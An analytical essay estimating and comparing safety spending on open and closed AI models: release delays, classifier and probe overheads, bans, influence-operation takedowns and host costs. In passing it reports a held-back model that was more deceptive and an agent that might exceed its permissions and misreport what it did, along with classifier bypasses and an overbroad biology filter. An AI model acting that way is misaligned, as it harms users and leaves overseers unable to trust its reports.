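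The 2% is a guess and could easily be too high. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was 25 days old when OpenAI held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day, at its developer conference, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that reportedly performed much like GPT-6 Astra. If holding back GPT-6.1 Astra reduced revenue by only 0.1%, the cost was about $3.6 million. That is still three times the figure for gpt-oss, but a company might well pay it for publicity.

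An open model's value can also fall quickly. If a rival releases a better model during the delay, the developer may lose most of the attention it hoped for. OpenAI faced that risk in July 2025, when Moonshot released Kimi K2. Such a loss is hard to price, but $1.2 million could be much too low.

Even an expensive delay may have little to do with protecting the public. An agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it did might delete a customer's files and report that all went well. Business customers would hate that, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. The gpt-oss delay cost less, but it concerned biological weapons and cyberattacks, whose victims would mostly not be OpenAI's customers. That delay is harder to explain by self-interest, although OpenAI had its reputation to protect.

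The Mythos restriction is probably the strongest closed example in this respect. It most obviously protected users of other companies' software, and Anthropic gave up sales to the general public to protect them. But the model's running costs make it unclear how much Anthropic gave up. If it had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted the model, it gave up much less than it appeared to.

### Delays that nobody announces

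Companies decide which delays to explain and how. OpenAI gave safety as the reason for only one of the two gpt-oss delays, and Meta doesn't seem to have explained why it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 later than promised.

The GPT-6.1 Astra announcement also came at a convenient time. Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, when their industry was under pressure to show that it could be held accountable. Having just held back a flagship would have been useful in that meeting. But *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the timing, and it would have had to explain the missing model at its conference anyway. Nor does the timing show that the stated reason was false, because the regressions were specific and a company seeking good publicity would be unlikely to admit that its new model was more deceptive than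 the old one.

Outsiders can't tell that a release is late if the company never promised a date. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, it would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin. The public couldn't have known whether Meta had found a safety problem that ruled out publication or just hadn't decided yet. The most cautious decision about an open model is never to publish it, and that usually doesn't show up as a delay.

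Differences in how companies announce and explain delays bias the comparison in both directions. Companies tend to announce flagships in advance because customers plan around them, so postponements are easier to notice. But they may also prefer to hide problems with a product they are selling. With an open model, a company loses few sales by admitting that it needs more tests, and it may gain credit with critics of open releases.

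OpenAI's history is a slightly better comparison because it covers several releases by one company. OpenAI delayed both of its main open language models since the start of 2019, GPT-2 and gpt-oss, citing safety. It announced no safety delay for most of its many closed models. This could mean that OpenAI is more careful with open releases, but there are only two cases, and both were unusual enough to attract special attention. The closed models it held back in 2026 were also far more capable than either, so the increase in closed delays may have more to do with capability than with openness.

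OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss for safety doesn't show that open models get more care, since the table includes closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta held back for the same stated reason. The table also doesn't show that open models get less care, and it can't be used to rank any two models by safety spending.

The column for known safety work is more useful. For gpt-oss, outside reviewers confirmed that OpenAI ran new experiments on their advice. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed the protections it had added and published some test results, but no outsider confirmed how it spent the weeks of delay. Meta has given much less detail about either of its two delays, and the 71-day wait is no better evidence of safety spending than the two-day one.

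## How much safety work does a closed model need after launch?

After launching a popular closed flagship, a developer can easily spend more on filters, investigations, identity checks, bounties and repairs than it spent on all the safety work before launch. An open model's developer avoids most of these costs, although it can choose to keep spending, and hosting companies may take over some of the work.

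### Filters that check every request

Filtering used to be expensive. In early 2025 Anthropic developed classifiers that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, even after Anthropic switched to a cheaper classifier.

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a system that needs much less compute. They first had one classifier read each answer together with the request behind it, which increased the compute needed. They then had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only about 10% of it to a larger one. Finally, they put a probe in front, a simple formula that checks numbers the main model already computes for signs of harmful content and so adds almost no compute.

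| Anthropic's filter | Added computing |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (early 2025) | 23.7% |
| One classifier that reads both together | About 36% |
| A small classifier, with a larger one for suspicious cases | About 7% |
| A probe, with a larger classifier for suspicious cases | About 1% |

The two middle figures are rough calculations from the relative costs that Cunningham and colleagues give. The last figure is an estimate for Claude Opus 4 traffic, from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

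The least expensive filter also performed best. In a month-long trial, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests, whereas the 2025 version had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the less expensive filter and found only one serious weakness. A developer could therefore spend over 90% less on filtering and still protect people better.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a newer figure. Its Fable 5 model, launched in June 2026, also has filters for cybersecurity, so the current overhead may be above 1%.

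Google has made a similar saving. Kramár, Engels and colleagues warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that checking every conversation with an equally capable model could double the cost of the service. To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, they combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged only the uncertain cases. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, and Google now uses such probes in Gemini. But the probes did little to stop attackers who kept adapting, so Google still has safety work to do after installing them.

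Some monitoring still has a much higher overhead. OpenAI gives a figure of 20% for its new safety monitoring, though this may include checks on the model's own behaviour as well as on users.

### Repairs after launch

The developer of a closed model can launch with a crude safeguard and improve it later. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, which it believed could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. At launch, a filter sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. More than 95% of sessions never triggered this switch, according to early figures from Anthropic quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that the filter was so broad that "What is protein?" set it off.

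Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules with expert advice, preparing new training data and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version made about 85% fewer switches on biology questions in tests. Anthropic says waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

Safety work done after launch weakens any comparison of spending before release. Anthropic did part of Fable 5's safety work while customers were already paying for the model. The developer of an open model can't postpone work this way, so its safety budget before release should look larger even if both models need the same amount of work.

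Some of the work on Fable 5 was also ordinary product improvement, since customers such as nurses are unhappy when their questions get blocked. In September, Anthropic released updated models that would interrupt some users about 60% less often over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Other repairs are quick. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. Anthropic took about as long to change a Fable 5 safeguard that would have quietly given worse answers to people who seemed to be developing rival models. After an outcry, it decided to tell those users that a weaker model was answering.

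Bounties are also more useful when the developer can fix what people find. Anthropic offered a bounty for breaking its first classifiers, and participants found one method that worked across many questions. The 1,700 hours of testing on the newer system would have cost $340,000 in labour at an assumed $200 an hour. That is small for a flagship model, but a developer has to repeat such tests as its models and the attacks on them change.

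### Identity checks

Strict filters get in the way of security researchers, who ask many of the same questions as criminals. OpenAI therefore offers vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Its access programme, Daybreak, requires them to verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they will use the model. The Next Web reported that since 1 September 2026 every individual account has also needed a hardware security key, a small device that confirms who is logging in.

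OpenAI has to run these checks and keep monitoring the people who pass them. Users also have to fill out paperwork and may have to pay for the key.

### Bans and investigations

Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The newer figure covers breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and its rules on where people may use its models, while the earlier page mentions only the company's usage policy. Some of the sixteenfold rise may therefore come from broader counting, and many of the banned users may have done nothing dangerous.

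Software must make most of these decisions, since bans average about 63,000 a day. But mistakes create work for people. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. If an employee spent ten minutes on each appeal, reviewing them all would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 70 people working full-time for those six months. Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation.

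Organised misuse takes more investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two influence operations whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. One group, based in Russia, appeared to control a supposed research centre in Latin America whose local staff seem not to have known who they worked for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the group used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. The other group, apparently in Iran, invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

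OpenAI rates influence campaigns from 1 to 6 for impact, and few get above 2. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that it gave the Russian one a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. OpenAI had been publishing these reports for two and a half years by then and was still finding serious campaigns. It had also announced bans on two groups of accounts probably run from China in June (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026) and on another Russian group in August (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

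This kind of misuse is hard for a filter to catch because a single request often looks harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that translating a text or creating a website could be innocent or part of an attack, depending on the context. In the Russian case, OpenAI worked out who probably ran the research centre partly from reports the operators had written with ChatGPT, which discussed pay, hiring and firing. If the operators had used a downloaded model, its developer would have had no accounts to examine or ban.

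Enforcement can also come late. The Iranian group's first known article appeared in July 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI's report, although OpenAI may have acted well before it published. The report doesn't include the number of investigators or the cost of their work.

### When the flagship overtakes the open model

These costs can quickly outweigh the work before release, as an invented example shows. A developer spends $40 million on an open model's safety before release and $2 million afterwards, for a total of $42 million. It spends $20 million on safety before launching its closed flagship, which it keeps in service for two years. A team that investigates misuse and handles appeals costs $5 million a year, bringing the flagship's total to $30 million before any spending on filtering.

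Answering a million queries costs $5,000 in computing, and the filter adds 1%, or $50. If people send the flagship q trillion queries over the two years, its lifetime safety spending in millions of dollars is:

F(q) = 30 + 50q

Safety spending on the two models is equal when 30 + 50q = 42, so q is 0.24, or 240 billion queries (about 330 million a day). If the flagship instead handles 3 trillion queries, filtering them at a two-hundredth of a cent each costs $150 million. That brings its total to $180 million, more than four times the open model's. In that case, the flagship gets far more safety work over its lifetime, despite getting half as much before release.

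The result depends heavily on how efficient the filter is.

| Computing added by the filter | Queries at which the two models are equal | Flagship's lifetime safety spending at 3 trillion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4 trillion | $45 million |
| 1% | 240 billion | $180 million |
| 5% | 48 billion | $780 million |
| 23.7% | 10 billion | $3.6 billion |

The flagship's safety spending would be about 85 times the open model's with the overhead of Anthropic's early 2025 filter, but nearly equal to it with a filter that cost a tenth as much as the newer one. Lifetime spending therefore depends on a model's popularity and its filter's efficiency at least as much as on the developer's caution.

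The example keeps the investigation team the same size however many people use the flagship. In practice, more users bring more bans and appeals, so the flagship would probably overtake the open model at a lower volume than in the example. A less popular closed model might never overtake it.

### Further spending on an open model

A developer can keep working on an open model's safety after publishing the weights, for example by releasing a separate model that checks requests and answers. Meta released the first version of Llama Guard in December 2023 and the fourth in April 2025. Google released ShieldGemma in 2024 to detect harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous material. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does a similar job.

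Companion filters protect honest companies' services against accidents and casual misuse, but attackers can run the models without them. OpenAI's bounty contest for gpt-oss could help developers build better models, and Google says Gemma 4 is safer than Gemma 3, but neither the contest nor the new version changed the copies people already had.

Recording this spending as zero would still be wrong. Building four generations of Llama Guard must have taken Meta considerable work, and a count that stopped at each Llama model's release would miss it. The filters also work with other companies' models, so their cost can't be assigned entirely to any one release.

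### What hosts and users pay

The company that hosts a model usually pays to run its companion filter. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) measured the effect of putting Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion weights, in front of a Llama model with 3 billion. Peak memory use was 22.8 gigabytes, compared with 6.5 to 7 for the small model with a built-in probe. The host might need a larger chip just for the filter. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, but TechInformed notes that the computing it requires and the delay it adds can make it impractical to leave on all the time.

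Probes can reduce these costs for hosts too. Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, built one to detect cyber misuse of its Beam model and provided instructions for adding it to two programs that hosts commonly use to run models. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the probe on a server with four chips and 64 simultaneous users. The server's output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared one of those chips and by 0.6% when it had a fifth chip to itself.

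The second figure looks better, but the host has to pay for 25% more chips, so each word of output costs about 26% more, compared with 5% more when the probe shares a chip. A large host might be able to spread the cost of the extra chip over several servers.

These costs can exceed the developer's. If hosts ran 1 trillion queries on the open model in the invented example and filtered them at the same $50 per million, they would pay $50 million, more than the developer's total of $42 million. Some of that money would pay for duplicated work. Seven companies offered Meta's Muse Spark Open on its first day, and each would need its own process for investigating and banning abusive customers. If only the developer serves a model, one team can do this.

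However, a host can save money by not filtering at all. Amazon, for example, leaves safeguarding to customers who host Ergo themselves, and they may spend nothing on it. Hosts don't seem to publish what they spend on safety for each model either, so the total for an open model is even harder to find than its developer's share. When someone runs an open model at home to misuse it, no host pays for filtering, and the user has no reason to.
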